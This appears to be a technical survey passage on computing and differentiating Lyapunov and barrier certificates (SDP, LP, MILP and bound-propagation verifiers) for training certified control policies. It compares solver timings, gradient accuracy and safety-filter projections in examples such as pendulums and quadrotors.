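With six state variables, the side of the matrix is 28 for a polynomial of degree 4, 84 for degree 6 and 210 for degree 8. The solver must also match C(n + 2r, 2r) coefficients, which is 210, 924 and 3,003 for these degrees. Interior-point solvers, the usual choice for SDPs of moderate size, solve a linear system with roughly one row per coefficient at every iteration. If that system is dense, the computation grows as the cube of the number of rows, so each iteration takes about 2,900 times as much computation at degree 8 as at degree 4.

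Wang and colleagues counted the variables in their largest example, which controls the orientation and spin of a rigid body with six state variables. The formula above gives the matrix side lengths below.

| Degree of certificate | Side of largest Gram matrix | SDP variables | LP variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 475 | 302 |
| 3 | 84 | 4,042 | 664 |
| 4 | 84 | 4,168 | 1,380 |
| 5 | 210 | 26,078 | 2,675 |
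| 6 | 210 | 26,502 | 4,849 |

The closed-loop dynamics are cubic, so the rate of change of a degree-d certificate has degree d + 2, and its Gram matrix must cover that degree rounded up to an even number. That matrix accounts for 84 to 88 per cent of the SDP variables in every row, so the number of variables jumps at degrees 3 and 5 and hardly changes at 4 and 6. With cubic dynamics, an engineer who needs more than a quadratic certificate may as well use degree 4.

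The SDP timed out at degrees 5 and 6, while the LP finished. Certification did not require these degrees, because both methods found a quadratic Lyapunov function for the system. The LP's smaller size also depends on the shape of the state space. If m inequalities define the set, they have C(m + D, D) products of degree at most D. The state space in this example is a ball, which needs only one inequality. A six-dimensional box has twelve faces, which give 1,820 products up to degree 4 and 125,970 up to degree 8. The corresponding Gram matrices have only 406 and 22,155 distinct entries, although the SDP also needs multipliers for the faces.

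### Solving and differentiating

On an Intel i7 computer with 16 GB of memory, Wang and colleagues measured these average times per training iteration:

| System and certificate | SDP | LP |
|---|---|---|
| Two-state polynomial system, barrier | 0.95 s | 0.58 s |
| Pendulum, Lyapunov | 1.03 s | 0.81 s |
| Lane keeping, Lyapunov | 0.45 s | 0.40 s |
| Lane keeping, barrier | 2.55 s | 14.8 s |
| Attitude control, Lyapunov | 7.32 s | 6.52 s |

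The LP was slightly faster whenever both methods used a quadratic certificate. For the lane-keeping barrier, the LP needed a higher degree and took almost six times as long. LP and SDP times should therefore be compared at the lowest degree that yields a certificate for each, since comparing them at the same degree can be misleading.

An SDP with 475 variables should not take seven seconds to solve, so much of that time probably went into building and differentiating the program. In 2026, Yang and colleagues compared their dOPT reduction with CVXPYLayers on a laptop, timing the solve (the forward pass) and the derivative (the backward pass) separately. Their test problems were random SDPs unrelated to control.

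| Matrix side | dOPT forward | dOPT backward | CVXPYLayers forward | CVXPYLayers backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.025 s | 0.003 s | 0.029 s | 0.069 s |
| 50 | 0.62 s | 0.19 s | 0.93 s | 6.8 s |
| 100 | 15.0 s | 6.9 s | 39.4 s | 115 s |
| 150 | 143 s | 83 s | failed | failed |

The forward times also differ because dOPT used the interior-point solver MOSEK and CVXPYLayers used SCS, a first-order solver. At side 100, dOPT's backward pass was nearly 17 times as fast as CVXPYLayers'. With the backward pass this fast, the forward solve takes most of the time, and Yang and colleagues name it as the main remaining bottleneck. For a loss that needs only the value gradient, the envelope rule would remove almost all of the 6.9-second backward pass, but the 15-second solve would remain. At side 150, a thousand updates with dOPT would take about 63 hours.

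Linear systems with quadratic certificates take much less computation, because the matrix needs only one row per state variable. Yang and colleagues adapted a benchmark in which a platoon of vehicles sometimes loses communication. With ten vehicles and 30 state variables, dOPT took 0.47 seconds for the forward pass and 0.026 seconds for the backward pass, compared with 5.6 and 4.9 seconds for CVXPYLayers. They used a stability margin in the loss to learn the platoon's dynamics, and did not train a policy.

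### What sparsity saves

Sparsity also reduces the computation in the forward pass. In the chain polynomial described earlier, only neighbouring variables interact. With 100 variables, a dense Gram matrix would be 5,151 by 5,151, with about 13 million distinct entries, while the 99 small blocks that replace it have 2,079 in total.

In a control problem, the policy has to preserve this structure. If every actuator in a chain of machines responds to the state of every machine, the rate of change of the certificate generally contains products of distant variables, and the small blocks no longer suffice. To keep the certificate sparse, an engineer can let each actuator read only nearby states, though this may lower the return.

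*Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning* measured the savings mostly on a binary optimisation problem, in which N variables take the values 1 and −1 and interact along a ladder-shaped graph. It is not a control problem, but its size is easy to vary. Three comparisons each changed one factor:

- **Derivative rule.** On the same sparse program, the envelope rule made a complete forward and backward call 1.62 times as fast as generic differentiation at N = 16 and 2.65 times as fast at N = 128, where the time fell from 520 to 196 milliseconds.
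- **Sparse or dense formulation.** At N = 16, the dense program took 1.4 milliseconds and the sparse one 3.3. The dense program remained faster up to N = 64. The sparse one was faster from N = 96 and had a 4.4-fold advantage at N = 256.
- **Reusing the program.** At N = 256, updating the coefficients of a stored program instead of rebuilding it cut the time per call from 99 to 73 milliseconds.

With larger blocks, N must be larger before the sparse program outperforms the dense one. In the families that Gursoy and Mansard tested, this happened at about N = 32(w − 1), where w is the side of the largest block. For blocks of side 8, N is about 224.

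The measured memory saving is much larger, but most of it comes from an inefficiency in the dense software. At N = 384, the dense implementation peaked at 164 GiB and the sparse layer at 1.69 GiB. The dense SDP has a matrix of side 385, whose distinct entries would fit in less than a megabyte. However, while converting the problem to standard form, the dense implementation built an index array with 385⁴ ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁰ entries, which alone took up about 164 GiB. A better conversion could avoid this array without using sparsity.

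There is less evidence from control problems. Gursoy and Mansard computed the same Lyapunov certificate with a sparse layer and with a dense formulation in CVXPYLayers, for a chain of eight coupled oscillators with 16 state variables and no policy to train. The sparse layer took 0.019 seconds for the forward pass and 0.0016 seconds for the backward pass, compared with 1.87 and 4.08 seconds for CVXPYLayers. The solvers and modelling software also differed, so sparsity cannot account for the whole gap.

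Only the pendulum experiments trained controllers. For a single pendulum, training took 52.9 seconds with the certificate in the loop and 11.4 seconds without it. For three coupled pendulums, a short test took 98.7 seconds with the certificate and 98.3 without, so the certificate solves added a negligible amount of time.

### Errors in the gradient

Gursoy and Mansard also checked their gradients on the binary problem against finite differences. A gradient passed if its absolute error was at most 0.0005 or its relative error at most 0.5 per cent. They tried three step sizes, and the table gives the smallest relative error for each method.

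| N | Sparse SOS layer | CVXPYLayers, dense | SDPRLayers, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.004% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 128 | 0.019% | 82% | 52% |
| 192 | 0.002% | 25% | 20% |
| 256 | 0.003% | 2.7% | 41% |
| 384 | 0.001% | not tested | not tested |
| 512 | 0.001% | not tested | not tested |

The sparse value gradient passed at all six sizes, and the dense baselines failed at all four sizes tested. Every solver reported an optimal solution, including in the cases that failed. With the sparse formulation, CVXPYLayers passed at N = 96 and 128 but failed at N = 192, so density alone does not explain the errors. Tightening the tolerance of SCS did not fix the dense result, and Gursoy and Mansard did not identify a cause.

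Yang and colleagues tested gradient accuracy on a different set of problems, random SDPs. They gave dOPT and CVXPYLayers the same forward solution and compared each method's value gradients with reference values from the envelope rule. The relative error was about 10⁻⁷ for dOPT and 0.5 to 1.1 per cent for CVXPYLayers, so the extra error must have arisen in the differentiation. Gradients of the solution itself have no such reference value, and the two methods disagreed on them by 0.8 to 2.5 per cent.

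A gradient with a relative error below 100 per cent still reduces the slack if the step is short enough. The larger problem is that the error changes the balance between reducing the slack and increasing the return. A slack gradient that is 82 per cent too small has the same effect on the update as cutting the penalty weight ρ to less than a fifth of its intended value. Training can then settle on a policy that fails the check, and the engineer may wrongly blame the certificate's degree.

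The simplest precaution is to use the envelope rule whenever the loss depends only on the slack or margin. It works with dense programs too, because it needs only the solver's primal and dual variables.

### Solver tolerance

The gradient of the optimal value can be much less accurate than the value itself. In the fertiliser example, at a levy of 2, a farmer who buys y units instead of the optimal 2 loses (y − 2)²/2 in profit. A solver that gets within 10⁻⁶ of the best profit can therefore be off by 0.0014 in y. The derivative of the best profit with respect to the levy is −y, so it can be off by the same amount, which is more than a thousand times the error in the profit.

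Computing solution gradients requires a linear solve, which adds another source of error. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), a survey of differentiable simulation, explains that the error depends on the problem's conditioning and on the accuracy of both the forward and backward solves, so a tight forward tolerance alone does not ensure an accurate gradient.

For small and medium SDPs, an interior-point solver is the safer default, since it usually reaches high accuracy in a few dozen iterations. First-order solvers need less computation per iteration but can take many more iterations to reach the same accuracy. They are more useful early in training, when the slack is large and a rough direction is enough. The engineer should tighten the tolerance as the slack approaches zero.

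### Warm starts and fewer solves

One policy update usually changes the certificate program only a little, so the solver can start from the previous solution. This warm start helps first-order solvers most. Interior-point solvers gain less because they need a starting point well inside the feasible region, and the previous optimum normally lies on its boundary. A warm start does not reduce the computation in the backward pass. As *Sequential Portfolio Optimizer (SPO-CPU and SPO-GPU)* (2026) points out, implicit differentiation requires one linear solve regardless of how many iterations the forward pass took.

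Sometimes the old certificate still holds after a policy update, so no new solve is needed. In the scalar system with λ = 0, B = x² − 2 certifies every θ ≥ 1, so it still holds when θ changes from 1.5 to 1.3. In a larger program, the engineer can keep B, add the changes in the coefficients to the matching Gram entries and compute the eigenvalues. If none is negative, the old certificate is still valid. This check takes far less computation than an SDP solve but gives no new gradient, so it best suits the stage where training improves the return of a policy that already passes.

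Gursoy and Mansard tested less frequent solves directly. The margins below measure how far the final controller passes the Lyapunov check.

| Schedule | One pendulum: time | Margin | Two pendulums: time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 44.9 s | 0.028 | 17.1 s | 0.0036 |
| Every 5 steps | 20.2 s | 0.024 | 1.5 s | 0.0025 |
| Every 10 steps | 18.8 s | 0.023 | 1.4 s | 0.0025 |
| Cheap training first, then every step | 22.1 s | 0.028 | 1.9 s | 0.0036 |

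Training without the certificate at first and adding it later kept the full margin in both systems and halved the time for one pendulum. Solving every five steps was about as fast but lost some of the margin. For two pendulums the loss was substantial, given that training with no certificate reached a margin of 0.0019. The 17.1 seconds include one unusually slow start, so the speed-ups for two pendulums are exaggerated. These are small systems, but adding the certificate later is a sensible default.

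### GPU solvers

GPUs help most when programs are large and medium precision is enough. *GPU-accelerated semidefinite programming for causal games* (2026), which studies a problem outside control, found that a GPU was slower than a CPU on the smallest SDPs but about twenty times as fast on the largest. *GPU Implementation of Second-Order Linear and Nonlinear Programming Solvers* (2025) reports an average speed-up of more than tenfold on large LPs at medium precision, but a smaller speed-up and many more failures at high precision. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) describes a solver that handles certain SDPs within minutes, even when their matrices have 170 million rows. The solver writes the matrix as a product of thin factors, which requires a low-rank solution, and a Gram matrix need not be low-rank.

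Most certificate programs in this literature are too small to use a GPU fully on their own, but a GPU can solve many at once. In *Scalable Deep Unfolding of Conic Optimizers* (2026), quadrupling the batch from 16 to 64 graph problems increased the total time only 1.5-fold for one type of problem and 3.4-fold for another. A verifier normally has one program per policy, but an engineer can still fill a batch by trying several values of λ, step lengths or training runs in parallel.

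Moving data between the CPU and GPU on every update can cancel the gain. In *Differentiating Through a Quadratic Cone Program*, Healey, Nobel and Boyd (2025) avoid these transfers by computing the derivative on the GPU. In their test, an iteration took 44.2 seconds, compared with 96.9 seconds for a CPU version that also used a different formulation. The test had no semidefinite constraints, although their software accepts them. Yang and colleagues left this software out of their comparison because its gradients varied with the choice of solver.

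According to CVXPY, CVXPYLayers 1.0 also runs on GPUs, with either Moreau or CuClarabel as the solver. Yang and colleagues excluded Moreau because it failed on their SDPs. *CuClarabel* (Chen, Tse and colleagues, 2026) lists four types of constraint that its parallel method supports, and semidefinite constraints are not among them, although Chen's *Clarabel* slides mention batched SDP operations. A CPU solver is currently the lower-risk choice for an SDP verifier.

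### A routine gradient check

Given the errors above, an engineer should test the gradient before a long training run and again whenever the solver, its settings or the certificate's degree changes. The test needs only a few solves, however many parameters the policy has:

1. Pick a random direction d in the space of policy parameters.
2. Estimate the slope of the optimal value along d by finite differences, with solves at θ + hd and θ − hd.
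3. Compare the result with the computed gradient multiplied by d.
4. Repeat for several values of h, and for both a failing policy and a passing one.

If each optimal value is accurate to δ, solver error can shift the estimated slope by δ/h, while the step h adds an error of about h²M/6, where M is the size of the third derivative. With M = 1, the best h is about 0.003 for δ = 10⁻⁸ and about 0.07 for δ = 10⁻⁴. *Mosaic* (2026), a benchmark of physics solvers, found that the best step varied by orders of magnitude between solvers, so a fixed step could make a correct gradient look wrong. The engineer should look for a range of h over which the estimate barely changes. If the estimates from the left and right of θ differ however small h is, the policy is probably at a kink, and the engineer should test at another θ.

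Such a check also catches programming mistakes. When Yang and colleagues tested the public code for *A Fully First-Order Layer for Differentiable Optimization*, its gradients differed substantially from those of dOPT and CVXPYLayers because of a wrong variable name. After they corrected that line, all three methods agreed.

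## Verifiers for neural-network policies

The certificate programs described so far need a polynomial policy, but most reinforcement-learning policies are neural networks. A network passes the state through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to every sum, most often the ReLU, max(0, z). No polynomial equals the ReLU on an interval with zero inside it, so when the rate-of-change condition includes a ReLU policy, the solver has no finite list of coefficients to match.

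### Polynomial programs with a network inside

The exact encoding of Detailleur and colleagues avoids this problem by adding a variable and a few polynomial constraints for each ReLU. Each ReLU's input is a weighted sum, so the network's weights multiply the unknown coefficients of the constraints' multipliers. The envelope rule covers this case, so a single solve can still give a policy gradient.

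The difficulty is the size of the program. With two state variables and 50 neurons, it has 52 variables, and the Gram matrix for a degree-4 polynomial has 1,431 rows, almost ten times as many as the largest random SDP in the dOPT timings. Sparsity can help, but a fully connected layer has little of it.

The stability conditions for a neural network are not convex when its weights are among the unknowns. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, cite non-convexity as the reason SDP and SOS tools are inapplicable to neural networks. If the network is fixed and the certificate is polynomial, the search is still convex but too large to solve. Hu and colleagues use an SDP in a small ball around the target, where a linear approximation of the system is enough. Elsewhere they use a solver that searches for counterexamples. It proves the condition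 if it finds none, but it doesn't supply a derivative.

An engineer can also have the network output the coefficients of a polynomial policy, which keeps the closed loop polynomial. To certify a network of useful size directly, most researchers use one of two other verifiers.

### Mixed-integer programs

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry et al., 2021) uses ReLU-type networks for the policy, the Lyapunov function V and a model of the dynamics, so the violation of the Lyapunov condition is also piecewise linear in the state. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can therefore find the exact maximum violation over a box of states. A MILP is a linear program in which some variables must be integers, here 0 or 1.

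With an LP or SDP verifier, the inner problem is to find a certificate. Here the training algorithm adjusts the weights of the certificate V along with those of the policy, so the inner problem is to find the state where the two violate the certificate conditions most.

The encoding needs bounds on each neuron's input. If z lies between −1 and 2, the constraints for y = max(0, z) are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 2β and y ≤ z + 1 − β, with β equal to 0 or 1.

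Setting β = 1 forces y = z, and setting β = 0 forces y = 0. Every neuron whose input can change sign needs its own β, so in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

For the gradient, Dai and colleagues hold each β at its optimal value and keep only the constraints that are active at the optimum. If these constraints form the linear system As = b, where s contains the state and the other continuous variables, the largest violation is

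γ(θ) = cᵀA⁻¹b + d.

A, b, c and d are all explicit functions of the weights θ, so ordinary backpropagation differentiates the formula. The formula applies when a tiny change in θ leaves the integer values and the list of active constraints unchanged.

Consider the system x′ = 1.5x + u, where x′ is the next state and x lies between 0 and 2. The policy u = −2 max(0, x − θ) acts only when x exceeds θ. With V = |x| and θ = 0.5, V changes by 0.5x when x ≤ 0.5 and by 1 − 1.5x when x > 0.5. The worst state is x = 0.5, where V rises by 0.25. In general, the worst state is x = θ, so the largest increase in V is γ = 0.5θ, and its slope with respect to θ is 0.5.

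The MILP formula gives a slope of 0.5 because it accounts for the worst state moving with θ. Training on x = 0.5 as a fixed counterexample would give a different slope. At that state, raising θ leaves the violation unchanged and lowering θ reduces it at a rate of 2. Most software treats the ReLU's derivative at zero as 0, so the learner would get a gradient of zero.

The assumption fails in this example when x = θ. The neuron's input is then zero, so both values of β are optimal. For either value, three constraints are active in two unknowns, so A has no inverse. *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (Wang, Andersson and Tron, 2024) uses a pseudo-inverse, which returns the least-squares solution. This works here because the extra equation is a duplicate and remains consistent as θ changes.

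They add that when the assumption fails, the gradient can still improve the network but is not guaranteed to. At θ = 2, the worst state also reaches the edge of the box. The true slope is 0.5 below that value and 0 above it. With β = 0, the pseudo-inverse gives a slope of 0.6, because the active constraints now conflict when θ changes and the least-squares solution is a compromise between them. The largest violation is still continuous at such points because it is the maximum of a continuous function over a fixed box.

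Dai and colleagues compared this gradient with training on a growing list of counterexamples:

| System | Counterexamples | MILP gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 states | 8.4 s | 224 s |
| Planar quadrotor, 6 states | 948 s | 1,005 s |
| Quadrotor, 12 states | no result after 5 days | 65.7 hours |

The counterexample method may overfit to its list of counterexamples when the state space is large. The comparison in the last row is inconclusive because it rests on only three runs. The certificate applies only to the network model of the dynamics. For the 12-state quadrotor, V sometimes rose in simulations of the original equations, although the vehicle still reached its target.

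Wang, Andersson and Tron build V from increasing functions so that it is positive away from the target by construction. This removes one of the two MILPs, and it cut training time by 24 to 90 per cent on four small systems. They also use a MILP gradient to enlarge the region of attraction, the set of states from which the system provably converges. For the region V ≤ r, the verifier finds the smallest l such that V(x) ≤ l‖x‖∞ throughout, where ‖x‖∞ is the largest coordinate of x in absolute value. A cube of half-width r/l then fits inside the region, so reducing l enlarges the cube. At each step, solving a small LP gives a direction that, to first order, reduces l without worsening the Lyapunov violation.

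If β may take any value between 0 and 1, the MILP becomes an LP, which solves much faster but only bounds the violation. For the neuron above, eliminating β leaves y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ (2/3)(z + 1), which form a triangle around the ReLU's graph. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) differentiates the value of this LP using its dual variables. For a fixed input, the derivative with respect to a neuron's bias is that neuron's dual variable ν, and the derivative with respect to a weight is ν times the value the LP assigns to the weight's input.

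These formulas treat the bounds −1 and 2 as constants, although they depend on the weights. In the exact MILP, any valid bounds give the same optimum. In the LP, the bounds set the top edge of the triangle, so Tsay adds a penalty on their width to approximate the missing part of the gradient. Training with such penalties made later optimisation over the networks up to four orders of magnitude faster. The networks approximated computationally demanding functions, so the result shows that gradients of an LP's value can shape a network, but not how well they train a policy.

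### Carrying bounds through a network

Bound propagation replaces each nonlinearity with simple upper and lower bounds and carries these through the network with ordinary arithmetic. It needs no solver, and software can differentiate the whole calculation.

The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. On the input interval [−1, 2], a ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2. Linear bound propagation, of which CROWN is the best-known form, keeps two straight lines:

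z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ (2/3)(z + 1).

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval. The lower line may have any slope from 0 to 1. CROWN uses 1 here because more of the interval is positive than negative, and would otherwise use 0.

To bound a whole network, CROWN works backwards from the output. It replaces each neuron with its upper or lower bounding line, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient, until only the input remains. Then it substitutes whichever end of the input interval gives the worst value.

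In a control loop, linear bounds can be much tighter than IBP. Take x′ = x + u with the policy u = −θ max(0, x), x in [−1, 2] and θ between 0 and 1. The next state lies between −1 and 2(1 − θ). Linear bounds recover this range exactly, because the lower line on max(0, x) gives x′ ≤ x − θx, which is at most 2(1 − θ), and the upper line gives x′ ≥ −1. IBP ignores the dependence of u on x and adds their intervals, which gives −1 − 2θ ≤ x′ ≤ 2.

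The gradients also differ. The linear upper bound has slope −2 in θ, so a learner trained to reduce the range strengthens the feedback. The interval upper bound has slope 0, and the interval lower bound moves outward as θ grows, so the learner would switch the feedback off. Feedback works because the input depends on the state, and plain intervals discard that dependence.

### Branch-and-bound training

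Even linear bounds are too loose over a large set of states. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, therefore divide the state space into boxes and keep dividing during training. Their method, CT-BaB, trains a policy and a Lyapunov function together. It defines a violation g(x) that is zero or negative if x lies outside the region V < ρ, or if V falls by the required fraction over one step and the next state stays in the region of interest. Linear bound propagation gives an upper bound ḡ on this violation over a whole box. The loss is the average over all boxes of

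max(0, ḡ + ε) + η max(0, g̃ + ε),

plus a term for the size of the region of attraction. Here g̃ is the worst violation that a quick gradient search finds in the box, ε is a small margin and η is a weight. Without the size term, training could meet the condition by shrinking the certified region to almost nothing.

After each epoch, CT-BaB halves every box whose bound is still positive. It tries splitting the box along each state variable and keeps the split that gives the lowest loss. A separate verifier, α,β-CROWN, checks the final networks and can start from the boxes that training produced.

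On a planar quadrotor with six state variables, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million in 1.5 hours of training. The bounds proved the condition on 95.6 per cent of them, and the final verifier took 49 seconds to handle the rest. The previous best method, which Lujie Yang and colleagues published in 2024, trained on counterexamples and took 1.1 hours to verify a region one sixteenth the size. In a harder version with eight variables, where the policy receives only some measurements, verification took 0.8 hours, compared with 8.9 for the previous method, and the verified region was 164 times as large. Without the boxes from training, the verifier had not finished after 12 hours.

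The certified regions are still small, filling about 1 per cent of the region of interest in the first task and 0.1 per cent in the second. The number of boxes can also grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and Shi and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it is restricted to low-dimensional systems.

For systems with random disturbances, *Training with Hard Constraints* uses a similar loss and proves that the certificate is valid when the loss is zero. If the bounds become exact as the boxes shrink, the loss of a valid certificate tends to zero.

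### DiffReach

Barrier and Lyapunov functions prove properties that hold indefinitely. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents *DiffReach*, software that instead encloses every state the system can reach over a fixed period. DiffReach stores each enclosure as a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that covers the error. To suit GPUs, it limits the polynomial to linear terms, or to linear terms plus a few that multiply the variables by time.

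For a neural policy in continuous time, the calculation alternates between two steps:

1. At each control update, CROWN bounds the policy's output over the current Taylor model.
2. The software holds that input constant and follows the differential equation to the next update, enlarging the error interval until it provably covers the true motion.

The two steps can share one format because DiffReach makes CROWN's upper and lower lines parallel. For the ReLU on [−1, 2], the tightest parallel pair is (2/3)z and (2/3)z + 2/3. This pair is equivalent to the Taylor model 1/3 + (2/3)z with an error of ±1/3. In the example above with θ = 1, it encloses x′ in [−1, 2/3]. This enclosure is looser than the exact range [−1, 0] but much tighter than IBP's [−3, 2].

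The training loss for a policy is L_track + λL_reach. L_track makes the policy reproduce the actions and trajectories of an existing controller. L_reach is the average of log(1 + W) over the training episodes, where W is the sum of the enclosure's widths over all state variables and time steps. The logarithm prevents a few very large enclosures from dominating the gradient. Training begins with one-step predictions and gradually lengthens the horizon, because networks early in training can produce enclosures too large to learn from. L_reach favours narrow enclosures regardless of their location, so a planner handles obstacle avoidance by penalising action sequences whose enclosures touch an unsafe region.

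Shen and Chou trained networks for a robot that pushes a T-shaped object and for a quadrotor. On 1,000 random initial sets, the enclosures were much tighter than those for ordinarily trained networks, and prediction or tracking was only slightly worse. Long horizons remained difficult. When they extended the quadrotor policy's horizon fivefold, the median enclosure had 18.6 times the volume that sampled trajectories covered, and 42 per cent of enclosures became infinite. Splitting the initial set into eight parts reduced these figures to 6.2 times and 24 per cent.

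The largest test used six quadrotors coupled by spring-like forces, with 72 state variables in total. DiffReach took 0.198 seconds to compute an enclosure for 100 steps of 0.02 seconds each, compared with 0.140 seconds for a single quadrotor. In the position variables, the enclosure was on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 sampled trajectories. The test measured only the enclosure calculation, over two seconds of motion, so it is not evidence that training can produce a certified policy for a system with 72 state variables.

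### The paradox of certified training

In image classification, training with tighter bounds often produces worse networks, even though tighter bounds prove more about a given network. Certified training there aims for a network whose answer provably stays the same when every pixel changes by up to a fixed amount. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with five kinds of bound. The last column gives the percentage of test images with such a proof.

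| Bound | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% |

The tightness score measures how much each method can prove about a network that ordinary training produced. hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, so a perfect optimiser could never do worse with hBox than with IBP. Jovanović and colleagues therefore look for the cause of its worse training results in how the bounds change with the weights.

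One cause is discontinuity in the bound. For the network max(0, x + w) + 1 with x between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1 for every w up to 1. When w ≤ 0, CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line of slope 0 and gets the exact minimum, 1. When w is positive, it uses a line of slope 1 instead, and the bound drops to w. At w = 0.1 the bound is 0.1, and gradient ascent on it raises w. Lowering w by 0.1 would raise the bound to 1, but the gradient at positive w doesn't reflect this jump.

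The other cause is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. The slope 2/3 in the ReLU example is u/(u − l), where l and u are the ends of the input interval. Both ends depend on earlier weights, and each further layer compounds these ratios. If the first-layer weights move along a line, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in the distance moved. For CROWN and DeepZ, the bounds are ratios of polynomials whose degree could, in the worst case, reach 60,000 in a network with three weighted layers of 100 neurons. Such functions can have many local optima.

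DeepZ is continuous but still scored lowest in this test, so removing the jumps is not enough. Jovanović and colleagues also tried modifying bounds to repair one property at a time, but this usually harmed another property, and none of the modified bounds beat IBP.

### Smoothing the loss

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, keep the tight bounds but average the loss over random changes to the weights, which turns a jump into a slope. In the example above, averaging the bound over noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a slope of −0.20 at w = 0.1, so the learner now lowers w.

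The smoothed gradient is estimated in two ways. PGPE evaluates the loss at pairs of opposite random changes to the weights and needs no derivatives, but it used 256 evaluations per update. RGS averages ordinary gradients at two randomly changed sets of weights and is up to 40 times as fast. However, ordinary gradients don't account for jumps in the loss, and in the example the average slope from RGS is +0.58, which has the wrong sign.

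RGS nevertheless worked well in practice. On MNIST with pixel changes of up to 0.1, a small network trained with CROWN's bounds reached 90.0 per cent certified accuracy with ordinary gradients, 91.5 with PGPE and 91.9 with RGS. Ordinary IBP training reached 91.2 per cent. On CIFAR-10, RGS with CROWN's bounds reached 59.3 per cent, compared with 56.4 for a leading IBP-based method on the same network.

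For larger pixel changes, the paradox persisted despite smoothing. With changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST, ordinary IBP training reached 77.2 per cent, while PGPE with CROWN's bounds reached 74.3. The IBP-based method also reached 63.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 with a much larger network, for which CROWN's bounds took too much computation. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still describes IBP as the method of choice for computing bounds in certified training, although the leading schemes now combine such bounds with training on adversarial examples.

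### What carries over to LP and SDP certificates

The discontinuity problem should be milder for a certificate program. CROWN's bound jumps because a fixed rule switches between two lower lines, whereas an LP can use both lines at once. For max(0, x + w) + 1, the triangle relaxation gives the exact minimum of 1 on both sides of w = 0. The optimal value of a slack program is also continuous under the conditions given earlier.

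Sensitivity is harder to rule out. An LP's value is also a piecewise ratio of polynomials in any policy weight that enters its constraint matrix. DeepZ is the closest analogue among the bounds in the table. It is tight, continuous and highly sensitive, and training with it produced the worst network. A higher-degree certificate could therefore accept more policies but still give the learner a harder function to minimise.

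The classification results may also transfer poorly to control. In the feedback example, the interval gradient would have switched the controller off, and CT-BaB trained successfully with linear bounds. CT-BaB's boxes become very small, so fewer neurons can change sign within each box and the different bounds move closer together. Shi and colleagues mainly compare CT-BaB with counterexample training, which does not show whether looser bounds would have done better or worse.

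The experiments on the paradox did not test LP or SDP certificates for control. Jovanović and colleagues excluded SDP bounds because they work only for smaller networks. A direct test would train the same policy with certificates of degree 2, 4 and 6, using both LPs and SDPs, and check every result with one strong verifier. If higher-degree certificates produced worse policies, an engineer could train with a low degree and raise it only for the final check. Smoothing would be the other remedy, but at 256 evaluations per update, a program that takes half a second to solve would add about two minutes to each update.

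## Building the safety constraint into the policy

The main alternative to certifying the whole policy is to leave the neural network unverified and correct its output with a run-time safety filter. At every time step, the filter checks the proposed action against a barrier inequality and, if the action fails, replaces it with the closest action that passes. This correction is a small optimisation problem whose solution can be differentiated, so the training algorithm can treat it as the last layer of the policy.

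### The closest safe action

Suppose the input enters the dynamics linearly, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, and the engineer has already chosen B and λ. At a given state, the rate-of-change condition dB/dt ≤ λB is then one linear inequality in the action, aᵀu ≤ b, with

a = g(x)ᵀ∇B(x) and b = λB(x) − ∇B(x)ᵀf(x).

If the network proposes the action v, the filter solves

minimise ½‖u − v‖² over u, subject to aᵀu ≤ b.

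A proposal that meets the inequality passes through unchanged. Otherwise the constraint is active, and the optimality conditions are u − v + za = 0 and aᵀu = b, where z is the multiplier. Substituting the first into the second gives z = (aᵀv − b)/‖a‖², and therefore

u = v − a(aᵀv − b)/‖a‖².

The filter moves the action straight to the boundary along a, the constraint's normal. With the state held fixed, the derivative is

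du/dv = I − aaᵀ/‖a‖².

This matrix maps the constraint normal a to zero and leaves every vector perpendicular to a unchanged. Backpropagation therefore removes the component of the reward gradient along a while the constraint is active.

### What the missing gradient does to learning

With the constraint u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1 and the reward −‖u‖², the best action is (0, 0), which is safe. If the network proposes (3, 1), the filter projects it to (1.5, −0.5), where the reward gradient is (−3, 1). Backpropagating through the projection leaves only (−2, 2), so training moves the proposal along the line u₁ + u₂ = 4 until it reaches (2, 2). The executed action is then (0.5, 0.5), where the reward gradient (−1, −1) is perpendicular to the constraint boundary. The projection removes all of it, so the network receives a gradient of zero and keeps proposing (2, 2).

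With a single input, the whole gradient disappears. For example, the earlier run-time filter with B = x² − 1.8 caps the input at −0.6 when x = 1, so every proposal above −0.6 produces the same action and the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. In practice, the gradient rarely disappears completely, because the network shares its weights across states and earlier actions still influence a and b through the state they lead to.

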